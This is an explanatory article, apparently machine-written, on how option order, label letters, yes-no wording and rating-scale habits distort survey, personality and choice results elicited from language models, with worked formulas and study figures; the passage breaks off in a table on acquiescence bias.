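# Answer-format biases behind the apparent opinions and choices of language models

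## How do researchers ask a language model for its opinion, and what can distort the answer?

Answer-format bias is any pull on a language model's answer that comes from the form of the reply rather than the content of the options. A model may lean toward the first item in a list, the letter "A" or the word "yes", whatever these stand for. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given language models opinion polls, personality tests and moral dilemmas and have interpreted the answers as the models' opinions, values or preferences. If an answer changes when someone swaps two options without rewording them, that interpretation is doubtful, at least until someone works out how much of the answer came from the options and how much from the layout.

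### From a prompt to a set of probabilities

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model continuing the phrase "So long and thanks for", with a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To write text, the model draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end and computes new probabilities for the next token. At a temperature setting of 1, the model uses the probabilities unchanged, while lower settings favor the most likely token more heavily.

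A language model also answers questions by predicting the next token. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and the marker "A:", the token "Charles" gets a high probability, because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. A researcher who wants a classification can compare token probabilities directly, without having the model write an answer. To find out whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone, Jurafsky and Martin compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with the probability of "negative". Opinion studies often compare the probabilities of the answer letters in a multiple-choice question.

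Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token over billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which can only continue text. They then train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and usually also on human judgments of which of two responses is better. The result is commonly called an instruction-tuned model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that the later stages bring out and refine one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, a survey of a base model collects answers from many simulated characters, while a survey of an instruction-tuned model collects answers from a single character, so one should not expect the two sets of answers to mean the same thing.

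### The survey prompt

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced the method that many later studies copied. They built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 questions in 15 polls that Pew Research ran on its American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 people in the United States. Pew's experts had already chosen the topics and tested the wording, and thousands of people had answered, so the researchers could compare the distribution of a model's answers with that of human answers. The questions were also multiple choice, so they were easy to turn into prompts.

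The prompt starts with the word "Question:" and the survey question, then lists the options on separate lines with a capital letter before each, and ends with the word "Answer:". In Pew's question about how well people understand what companies do with their data, "A" stands for "A great deal", "B" for "Some", "C" for "Very little", "D" for "Nothing" and "E" for "Refused". This layout comes from exams for language models; Jurafsky and Martin show it with a computer science question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. A model's knowledge of the correct answer to an exam question may outweigh a mild bias toward some letter, but there may be much less to outweigh that bias when the question asks for an opinion.

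Santurkar and her coauthors then read off the probability of each letter as the next token, ignored all other continuations, and rescaled the letters' probabilities to sum to one, treating refusal separately. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.30, "B" 0.10, "C" 0.05, "D" 0.05 and "E" (refusal) 0.10, the remaining 0.40 is spread over other text. The reported opinion is then 60% "A great deal", 20% "Some" and 10% each for C and D, and the refusal rate is 0.10 divided by 0.60, or about 17%. The 0.40 that went to other text is not counted, though some of it might have been the start of "I don't have personal views".

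Santurkar and colleagues kept the options in Pew's order, since a scale from "A great deal" to "Nothing" has a natural direction, and repeated the analysis with shuffled options to check their main results. In a footnote, they explain that they do not think language models have opinions of their own, and that the answers reflect the people who helped make the models. Among the nine models they tested, one of the most heavily tuned, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, put more than 99% of its probability on approval of Joe Biden. That fits a single character better than a crowd, though it is one example from an old model.

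In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this procedure the de facto standard and use it to ask 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. Other researchers have used this procedure, or a similar one, for three other kinds of question.

One method is a rating scale, such as the five-point Likert scale that psychologists often use, which runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality tests with this kind of scale to 13 small open models, each playing one of five described people. They reworded the description, the test items and the task instruction, and changed the symbols for the options (1 to 5, I to V, A to E and so on), all without changing the meaning. In most of the models, changing the instruction or the symbols shifted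 the answers more than rewording the description or the test items did.

Researchers also ask yes-no questions, such as whether the model approves of a given act. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that a "yes" is at once a verdict, a particular word and, very often, the first option listed.

The last is the forced choice between two outcomes, in which the model must pick one and cannot express a tie or abstain. A researcher describes two outcomes, such as a donation to a hospital and a donation to a school, labels them "A" and "B", and asks which the model prefers. With enough such pairs, the researcher can estimate a score for every outcome, though the scores can be no more reliable than the choices. The usual method is to fit a random utility model, which predicts choices from differences in score plus some noise.

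### Three ways to record the reply

Some researchers use first-token probabilities instead of having the model write an answer. As in OpinionQA, they compare the probabilities of the letter labels at the point where the answer would begin. One query gives the whole distribution over the options, with no sampling noise. However, the model might have started with "My answer is" or a refusal, and then the researcher is comparing probabilities for openings the model would seldom produce. Commercial providers also tend to reveal only the most probable tokens, so some options may have no reported probability.

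Sampling answer letters comes closer to polling people. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) told each model to reply with one of the letters, set the temperature to 1, and repeated the request until they had 50 valid answers per question. With 50 answers and a true share of 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so detecting small shifts requires averaging over many questions. The method also works only if the model returns valid letters often enough, and the team dropped GPT-4 because it so rarely did. Some researchers avoid this problem by using software that blocks every output except the listed options.

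With free text, the model answers in its own words, and a second step, often another call to a language model, assigns the answer to one of the options. This method is the closest to ordinary use, but the classifier can make mistakes, and it needs a rule for answers that never commit to an option. Huang used a separate model to classify the answers and gave it a category for "no clear commitment".

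How a researcher records the answer can change the result. *My Answer is C* (2024) reported that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models go on to write, and *Look at the Text* (2024) found the written answers more robust to changes in the prompt. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight recording methods on political surveys, with the options given as letters or as full text, and in the original or reversed order. It measured agreement between these versions with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. For the largest models, with 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, a choice restricted to the listed options scored 0.74, and free text classified afterward scored 0.76. For the smallest models, no method scored above 0.34. The models were predicting the votes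 and attitudes of described people, so these figures are more relevant to the stability of the recording methods than to any opinions of the models' own. In 2026, Schwager and colleagues still called the first-token probability the standard readout, while acknowledging that it diverges from open-ended answers.

### What survey research knows about people

People's answers also depend on the order of the options. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, gathered 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys in which a random half of the respondents heard two options in one order and the other half heard them reversed. On average, respondents chose an option 2.19 percentage points more often when it came last than when it came first. About 19% of the experiments showed a statistically significant shift toward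 the last option, and under 2% showed one toward the first. In written surveys, as Tjuatja and colleagues note, people tend to favor options at the top of the list instead.

People also tend to say yes to a statement whatever it claims, a bias survey researchers call acquiescence. Tjuatja and her coauthors built question pairs to test models for it. In one pair, a neutral Pew question offers a choice between a more united and a more divided country, while its counterpart begins "Wouldn't you agree" and offers only yes and no.

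Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, offered an explanation that could cover both habits. Answering a survey well takes effort and brings little reward, so some respondents, especially tired ones near the end, settle for an acceptable answer. They may choose the first or last option because of its position, or agree regardless of the content. The term satisficing comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for accepting a satisfactory solution without looking for the best one. Krosnick and Alwin tested the idea on a survey that asked Americans to rate how important 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners, are in a child. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and less educated respondents distinguished less between them. Krosnick and Alwin expected people who cared about the topic to distinguish more, but parents did so no more than people without children. Including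 people who hardly distinguished between the qualities also distorted the results. The correlation between valuing obedience and valuing independence was only −0.12 in the full sample, but went as far as −0.47 as these people were removed.

The terms used in this research can be applied to language models more safely than its explanation can. A telephone respondent may have half forgotten the first option by the time the interviewer reads the second, whereas a model has the whole list in its input. Nor does a model get tired in the middle of a questionnaire that a researcher sends as separate requests. If models lean toward the first or last option, the cause must be how they process text and how they were trained. A researcher can also ask the same model a question in both orders, as often as necessary, without the model remembering the earlier question, which is impossible with a person.

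### Position, label and stance

A position effect is a model's tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. A label effect is a tendency to choose an option because of the letter, number or word that labels it. Stance is the part of the answer that depends on the content and stays the same when the format changes.

A model's preference for a label is easy to confuse with a preference for a position, because "A" normally comes first. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose "D" on 22 of 50 four-option questions, when chance would give about 12 or 13. "D" was also always the last option, so the count could not show whether the letter or the position was responsible. Researchers can separate the two by printing the letters out of order and checking whether the extra choices still go to "D" or to whichever option is last. The system's developers instead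 asked each question three times, moving the option texts between the letters, and took a majority vote, which reduces both effects without distinguishing them.

Counterbalancing also works for opinions. Researchers ask the question with the options in every order and average the results. Suppose a model choosing between outcomes X and Y picks X 90% of the time when X is listed first and 30% of the time when X is listed second. A researcher who used only the first order would report a strong preference for X, while one who used only the second would report a clear preference for Y. The adjusted response is the average of the two, 60%, and the position pull is the difference between them, 60 points. Holbrook and colleagues found an average pull of about 2 points in people.

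Huang writes the two parts as separate quantities. If p₁ is the share choosing X when X comes first and p₂ the share when it comes second, then

z = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and b = p₁ − p₂.

In the example, b is 0.6 and z is 0.2. The stance estimate z runs from −1 (always Y) to 1 (always X), so 0.2 corresponds to choosing X 60% of the time on average. Both numbers are worth reporting because a model that chooses X 60% of the time in either order also has a z of 0.2, but its b is zero.

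A plain average also makes an assumption about how the pull works. Huang models the choice with a logistic curve, in which the stance and the pull add up on an underlying scale and the curve turns the sum into a probability. Under that model, one would average the log-odds of 90% and 30% instead of the percentages, and the answer without the pull would be about 66% rather than 60%. The two methods can differ widely when one share is close to 0% or 100%. For 99% and 30%, the plain average is 64.5% and the logistic estimate is about 87%. Most studies use the plain average, which at least requires no explicit model of the bias.

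Counterbalancing takes many more queries as the list grows, because four options have 24 possible orders and five have 120. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran every order for questions with up to six options and capped the number at 5,000 for longer ones. With OpenAI's models, where each query cost money, they capped it at 50.

Researchers also want to know how spread out the answers are, and for this they use normalized entropy. It runs from 0, when the model always gives one option, to 1, when all options are equally likely. For n options with probabilities p₁ to pₙ the formula is

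H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) / log₂ n.

Dividing the entropy by log₂ n makes questions with different numbers of options comparable. With X first, the model in the example gives 90% and 10%. The two entropy terms are 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 and 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332, which sum to 0.469. Since log₂ 2 is 1, the normalized entropy is 0.47.

| Order of the options | Chooses X | Chooses Y | Normalized entropy |
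|---|---|---|---|
| X listed first | 90% | 10% | 0.47 |
| X listed second | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |
| Average of both orders | 60% | 40% | 0.97 |

When a model's answers are averaged over both option orders, the average can be more spread out than the answers in either order. A model that always picks the first option has an entropy of 0 in each order but 1 after averaging, and a model that picks at random also has an entropy of 1 after averaging. The difference between these models matters in practice because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that many models' survey answers are close to evenly spread after averaging over the orders.

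## How strongly do option order and label letters move a model's choices?

Option order and label letters strongly affect a model's choices when the content of the options doesn't clearly favor one of them, and weakly otherwise. Researchers first measured these effects on exam questions, where they could count the wrong answers. Most of the extreme results come from more recent experiments on choices with no correct answer, which are closer to opinion questions.

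### Early measurements on exam questions

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reordered the options in five multiple-choice tests for GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT. They used the answer key to work out the highest and lowest accuracy that reordering could produce. On a logic test where GPT-4 got 92.3% right in the original order, its highest and lowest accuracy were 13 points apart, and InstructGPT's were 74 points apart. Random shuffling changes accuracy much less, because these ranges assume that every question appears in its most or least favorable order.

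Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that position matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options. In their data, the gap was wider on tests where the models made more errors. Questions whose answers changed with option order often had two nearly synonymous options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive" for goods in a shop. Keeping only the top two or three options hardly changed accuracy, so the difficulty lay in choosing among them. When asked whether more than one option could well be right, the models answered yes for over 94% of the affected questions. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for the unaffected questions.

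In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer to the same letter and tested 20 models. Meta's llama-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the answers in their usual places, 68.2% with all of them at "A" and 41.2% with all of them at "D". On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters, it chose "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" 15.8%. Each model favored fairly similar letters across tests. However, models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same text, favored different letters, so Zheng and colleagues doubted that letter frequency in the training data fully explained the bias.

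### Moving letters and contents independently

These results do not separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the position. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate them in two ways. In one, they printed the letters out of order, which spreads a position effect evenly over the letters. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text.

Zheng and colleagues grouped questions by whether the correct answer was "A", "B", "C" or "D" and measured the bias as the standard deviation of the four accuracies. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the letters in order, 5.1 with the letters shuffled and 1.0 with no letters. They concluded that the labels were a main cause of the bias, and that position effects were present but irregular. Some models, including llama-30B, kept a pronounced bias without letters. The test without letters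 does not fully isolate the effect of the labels, because it also changes how the model answers. The model has to write out a whole option, or the researcher has to compare the probabilities of whole options.

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, tested GPT-4 on a task with no correct answer. They showed it three sets of items, such as three groups of five countries, and asked whether the second or third set was closer to the first. The sets were drawn at random, so neither the second nor the third should be favored on average. They varied five features of the prompt: the kind of label (letters or symbols), the order of the labels, the order of the sets, whether the question asked for the "closer" or the "farther" set, and whether GPT-4 had to explain its answer. Testing every combination gave 32 prompts for each of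 the 180 triplets.

The label order and the set order together give four layouts. The table shows what a model would choose in each if it followed only the content (and found Set 2 closer), only the position (first) or only the label ("B").

| Layout | Follows content | Follows position | Follows label |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: Set 2, then C: Set 3 | Set 2 | Set 2 | Set 2 |
| C: Set 2, then B: Set 3 | Set 2 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
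| B: Set 3, then C: Set 2 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 3 |
| C: Set 3, then B: Set 2 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 2 |

The first layout alone cannot separate the effects of content, position and label. Most counterbalanced studies swap only the contents, which adds the third layout. This separates content from format, but position and label still predict the same answers. Adding the second layout, in which the labels change places, separates position from label. With the fourth layout, each set appears once with every combination of position and label.

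GPT-4 chose the first option in 63% of cases and "B" over "C" in 74%, whereas an unbiased model would be near 50% on both. When the symbols "%" and "*" replaced the letters, the label effect nearly vanished, and GPT-4 chose "%" 54% of the time. But it chose the first option 73% of the time with symbols, compared with 54% with letters. Brucks and Toubia suggest that a model relies more on position when the labels are weaker cues. Replacing letters with unfamiliar symbols may therefore reduce label bias but increase order bias.

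GPT-4 also chose the first option more often when asked which set was closer (70%) than when asked which was farther (56%). Asking for an explanation reduced the share of first-option choices from 68% to 58%. GPT-4 was most biased when the letters were in order and the prompt asked for the closer set, which is probably how most people would write it. With that prompt, it chose "B", the first option, 92% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 was most biased when the labels were symbols, choosing the first option 99% of the time.

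Brucks and Toubia also repeated the experiment with single words in place of sets and added a sentence telling the model that they had randomized the order and labels. GPT-4 chose the first option 64% of the time with that sentence and 65% of the time when they instead told it that they had chosen the order themselves. With either sentence, Llama 3.1 switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. Telling the models about the randomization therefore didn't remove the bias, but taking the majority answer over all 32 prompts brought both models back to 50%.

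Position effects also appear without any labels. In Crow Tech's *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random* (2026), the developer Daniel Alonso gave 42 models 30 pairs of words, such as "sweet" and "bitter", and asked them to pick one word from each pair with no context. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the models picked the first word 67.5% of the time. This is one person's audit, with ten repetitions per condition. The calls for some models also went to several hosting companies, whose results differed by up to about 8 points. But the audit covers many more models than the academic studies, and its average agrees with theirs.

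### Two identical portfolios

If the two options are the same, any preference between them must come from the format. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used identical options in one of six tests of whether a model's choices fit a stable utility function. They described two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) and required the model to answer with a single token, "A" or "B". They ran 170 prompts in which the two portfolios had the same figures on seven models with downloadable weights, for which they could read the exact first-token probabilities, and on five commercial models.

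Their index for this test compares the probabilities of the two labels:

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)).

The index R is 1 when the two labels have equal probability and 0 when one label gets everything. The favored label's share of the probability is 1 − R/2, so an index of 0.8 means a split of 60% to 40%. Of the seven open-weight models, all but Gemma 4 leaned toward the first option. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest index, 0.836, which still means a 58% share for the favored option. Three models gave one of the two identical portfolios more than 99% of the probability. The commercial models were no more balanced. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest index among them, 0.072, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet had an index of 0.000.

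"A" always came first in these prompts, so this test alone does not separate the effect of position from that of the label. Buchanan and Foster also tried randomly selected tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that position caused most of the effect. Small changes in wording or layout had large effects. Ministral 3 scored 0.088 with the standard prompt and 0.725 when the same figures appeared in a compact layout. Gemma 2 fell from 0.797 to 0.173 when "portfolio" replaced "option" and "select" replaced "choose".

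The gap between an average of 58% and an average of over 99% partly reflects how extreme each model's probabilities are in general, not just how biased it is. Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities shift little in response to anything, including the returns. Buchanan and Foster used pairs of portfolios that did differ to estimate the pull toward the first option and the effect of one extra percentage point of expected return, both in log-odds. Dividing the first by the second gives the extra return that would cancel the pull. It is about 4.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and about 2.2 for Qwen 3 14B, even though Llama 3.1 8B looks nearly neutral on identical portfolios and Qwen 3 14B gives one of them a probability over 99.9%.

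### When the content decides and when it does not

Identical options are an extreme case, and Buchanan and Foster argue that a bias between them has no economic consequence, since the model ends up with the same portfolio either way. Their appendix also gives figures for three kinds of pairs in which the portfolios differ. In the first, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. In the second, the portfolio with the higher return also had a higher risk, so the choice depended on taste. In the third, the two portfolios had equal value according to the utility function that Buchanan and Foster had fitted to the model. They asked the model about every pair in both orders and counted how often it chose the same slot both times, which means that position decided the choice.

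| Model | Average share of the favored option, identical portfolios | Position decides: return against risk | Position decides: equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | over 99.9% | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 99% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | over 99.9% | 4% | 36% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 96% | 9% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 60% | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 58% | 14% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 87% | 15% | 59% |

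Position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of the choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of the choices between portfolios of equal value. So the bias also affects choices that reveal a taste for risk, not just choices between identical portfolios.

The logistic model from the previous section, which adds stance and pull, predicts this pattern. Let c be the advantage of X's content in log-odds and p the pull toward the first option. The first option's log-odds are p + c when X comes first and p − c when Y does. The language model chooses the same slot in both orders exactly when |p| is larger than |c|. In Buchanan and Foster's data, the average |c| was 6.1 for the clear cases, 4.2 for the choices between return and risk, and 1.8 for the pairs of equal value.

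With a pull of 1 and a content advantage of 6.1, the model chooses X with a probability of 99.9% when X is first and 99.4% when it is second, a barely noticeable difference. If the advantage is 0.5, the probabilities are 82% and 38%, so the answer reverses with the order. A test on easy questions can therefore make a model look unbiased without showing how it will answer questions on which it leans only slightly.

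The pull seems to grow when the options are alike. Buchanan and Foster estimated Qwen 3 14B's average pull at 1.38 on the portfolios that differed. At that strength, the first of two identical portfolios would get about 80% of the probability. It actually got over 99.9%, which requires a pull of more than 7. The additive model is still a useful approximation.

In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) varied how uncertain models were when choosing between two answers. They gave five models 7,609 Italian reading-comprehension questions in three versions. The easiest included the passage containing the correct answer, the second left the passage out, and the third offered two irrelevant answers. With the passage, four of the five models were at most about 2 points more accurate when the correct answer came first, while Llama 3.1 8B was 9 points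 more accurate. Without the passage, Llama's accuracy was 66% when the correct answer came first and 29% when it came second.

With two irrelevant answers, Llama 3.1 8B chose a given answer 65% of the time when it came first and 11% when it came second. Llama failed to give a valid answer to about a quarter of these questions, which lowers both percentages. The experiment had only three levels of uncertainty and no numerical scale for them, so it cannot establish Labruna and colleagues' claim that the bias "grows exponentially" with uncertainty. Gemma 3 also changed much less than Llama did. The direction of the change still supports Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture, this time with an experiment that changes the uncertainty while keeping the questions the same.

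Labruna and colleagues also used 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. One reply in each pair had persuaded the original poster, and the models had to pick the more persuasive one without seeing the original post. Microsoft's Phi-4 picked the successful reply 18% of the time when it came first and 82% when it came second. In Huang's notation, its stance estimate z is about 0 and its position pull b is −0.64. Its answers carried almost no information about which reply had worked, but a researcher who always put the successful reply second would have concluded that the model was a good judge of persuasiveness.

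### Survey averages and prices

Researchers often compare a model's average answers to survey questions with those of people. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested Microsoft's small model phi-3 on 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and beliefs. They used phi-3 alone, phi-3 with a prompt describing a demographic group, and OpinionGPT, a set of versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts by such groups. For each version, they drew 500 answers per question and rescaled the mean answer to a range of 0 to 1. A shift of 0.20 in this range equals 0.6 points on a four-point scale and 1.8 points on a ten-point scale. If reversing the order of the answers moved a model's mean by 0.20, a difference of that size between the model and a human population could come from answer order alone.

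*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) estimates what models would pay for features of a hotel room, such as a harbor view or free cancellation. Each model made 240 choices between pairs of rooms on behalf of a user, and the researchers fitted a random utility model to the results. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room. The researchers dropped it and three other small models from the main analysis because of order bias, poor fit and estimates that implied a preference for higher prices.

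The three larger models produced more sensible prices, but they were still biased. The fitted equation includes a constant for option "B", which should be zero if only the rooms matter. It was −1.98 for Llama 3.3 70B and −2.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so both leaned toward "A". Reusens and colleagues use the price coefficient to convert the other features into money. The same conversion puts the advantage of being option "A" at about HK$960 a night for Llama 3.3 70B, and about HK$660 when the researchers swapped the rooms. For comparison, the rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, and guests in an earlier human study would pay HK$771 for the harbor view.

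For Gemini 3.1 Pro, being option "A" was worth only about HK$100 to HK$150. Its constant was larger than Llama's, but its choices depended much more on the price and the other features, so the constant rarely mattered. GPT-4o had no significant constant in the first run, but it leaned toward "B" when the researchers swapped the rooms. Because "A" always came first, these figures combine the effect of position with any effect of the letter.

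### Which direction, and which models?

Models most often lean toward the first option, but some do not. In Alonso's audit, GPT-5.4 picked the second word 65% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash was close to neutral. People in Holbrook and colleagues' telephone experiments also leaned toward the last option.

The direction of a model's position bias can also change with the questions it is given. In the study by Labruna and colleagues, all five models favored the second reply in the Reddit pairs, but four of them favored the first option when choosing between two answers to a general question. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the stronger argument in online debates often comes second, as a rebuttal, and that the models may have picked up this pattern. They did not test this explanation. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, Qwen 3 8B leaned toward the first portfolio on one selection of portfolio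 pairs and toward the second on another, with the same prompt. A researcher therefore cannot measure a model's position effect once and subtract it from later results on other questions.

On questions with correct answers, option order and labels generally affect larger models less. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models across a range of sizes and reports the largest swings for Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest. In *RBCorr* (2026), larger and instruction-tuned versions of a model spread their answers more evenly over the labels than smaller versions and base models did. One exception was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which had the strongest preference for option "1" of all the models tested on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The hotel study fits the trend, since the models that could not overcome the order bias were all small.

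Larger size does not reduce position bias when the options are equally good. On identical portfolios, Llama 3.1 70B was much further from an even split than Llama 3.1 8B, and the same was true of Qwen 3 14B compared with Qwen 3 8B. Newer models are not reliably less biased either. Brucks and Toubia found that GPT-3 chose the first option 53% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 63% of the time. The two kinds of test probably differ because larger models know more and react more strongly to content, so fewer of their choices are close. When a choice is close, their more extreme probabilities can also strengthen the position effect.

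The effects of reasoning before answering are mixed and also seem to depend on the kind of question. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* reports that adding "Let's think step by step" reduced position bias for almost all models on questions with correct answers, although Zheng and colleagues had seen little benefit with gpt-3.5-turbo. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain themselves before choosing a portfolio, position bias became stronger in all four. By their estimates, Llama 3.1 8B would choose the first of two equally attractive portfolios 54% of the time without an explanation and 93% with one. For Qwen 3 8B, the bias also changed direction, from 58% for the first portfolio to 24%. Reasoning can settle a question that has a correct answer, but neither of two equally attractive portfolios is better, so the explanation may simply justify whichever option the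 model already favored.

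## Do models agree too readily, or favor the middle or the ends of a rating scale?

Some language models lean toward "yes" or "agree" and others toward "no", whereas people tend to agree. The direction can change with the model's size or the wording of the question. Models are more alike in how they use rating scales. In recent comparisons, most choose the middle of the scale more often than people do and the ends less often. These habits directly distort results because researchers convert rating-scale answers to numbers and average them.

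### What each bias does to a score

A personality test usually measures a trait with several statements, each rated from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Agreeing with a forward-keyed statement, such as "I am talkative", indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed one, such as "I am not talkative", indicates less. Before averaging the answers, the researcher replaces each reverse-keyed answer x with 6 − x.

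Suppose a model answers "agree" (4 on a five-point scale) both to a statement that it is talkative and to a statement that it is quiet. The second answer is reverse-scored as 2, so the average is 3, the middle of the scale. A respondent who is neither talkative nor quiet would also score 3, but the model has only agreed with two contradictory statements.

Two simple formulas separate the trait from the bias. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each answer as the sum of a trait, a response bias and noise. The trait moves forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers in opposite directions, while the bias moves both in the same direction. If F and R are the average answers to the two kinds of statement before flipping, and m is the midpoint of the scale, then

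trait = m + (F − R) / 2 and bias = (F + R) / 2 − m.

| Answer to "I am talkative" | Answer to "I am not talkative" | Trait score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The bias toward agreeing cancels out of the score only if the test has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements. On a 1-to-5 scale, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 3 on a balanced test, 3.6 on a test with eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed statements, and 4 on a test with no reverse-keyed statements.

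Reverse-keyed statements do not expose a preference for the middle of a five-point scale, because a 3 is still a 3 after flipping. A respondent who would otherwise answer 5 to a statement and 1 to its reverse might answer 4 and 2, which lowers the trait score from 5 to 4 with no sign of bias. A preference for the ends makes mild opinions look strong. To detect either preference, researchers need a comparison, such as people's answers to the same statements or answers to the same question on a scale without a middle option.

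Models can also favor certain numbers on a scale, whatever the words attached to them. *LMLPA* (2024) reversed the rating scale for a 44-item personality test, and GPT-4-Turbo's ratings changed on 16 items, even at temperature 0. To offset this kind of bias, *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which asks models to rate moral statements from 1 to 7, averages the answers on a normal scale and on an inverted one, where 7 means "strongly disagree". This removes a bias toward high numbers, but not one toward the word "agree" or the middle of the scale.

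### The comparison with people in 2023

Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether models show the biases known from surveys of people. They built 2,578 pairs of questions from Pew surveys, each pair with an original and a modified version. Five kinds of modification produce known biases in people:

- Rewording a neutral question so that it invites a "yes" makes people agree more.
- Asking whether to "forbid" something gets a different result from asking whether to "allow" it, because people are reluctant to forbid.
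- Reversing the options changes how often people choose each one.
- Removing "don't know" tends to send undecided people to the middle of the scale.
- Adding a middle option draws people away from the options on either side.

Three other modifications introduced different kinds of spelling error, which do not affect people's answers.

Nine models, from Meta's Llama 2 series and from OpenAI, each gave 50 answers to each version of a question. If a model answered like people, its answers would shift in the same direction as people's after the first five modifications and would not change because of spelling errors. No model did this. Some answers shifted significantly in the opposite direction, and spelling errors also changed the answers significantly. Models trained further on human preferences were less sensitive to the five modifications but more sensitive to spelling errors.

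Only 176 of the pairs tested acquiescence, so the evidence on it was thinner than the total suggests. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also objects to their wording, because when a question begins "Wouldn't you agree", it isn't always clear whether "yes" means agreement.

Later results support this objection. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked models whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", and then whether it was "not correct" or "not valid". The right answers were the same for both wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to the first wording 23.5% of the time and to the second 84.5%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rates were 10% and 66%. The models may have taken the second wording as a request for confirmation, as a listener often would.

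### Some models lean toward "yes" and others toward "no"

Braun tested five models for acquiescence with 37,975 question variants in English, German and Polish, drawn from nine classification tasks on legal texts. For example, a neutral question asked whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed that it was valid. A model that acquiesces as people do would call more clauses valid when asked whether it agreed that they were.

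In English, the opposite happened. When the neutral question became a yes-no question, all five models called fewer clauses valid or, more generally, chose the first-named answer less often. Braun concluded that the models are biased toward the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun's counts for English do not fully support the conclusion about the word. The table uses those counts to show the share of responses that rejected the first-named answer. In the last column, rejecting it means answering "yes".

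| Model | Neutral question | "Is it ...?" | "Do you agree ...?" | "Do you disagree ...?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% |

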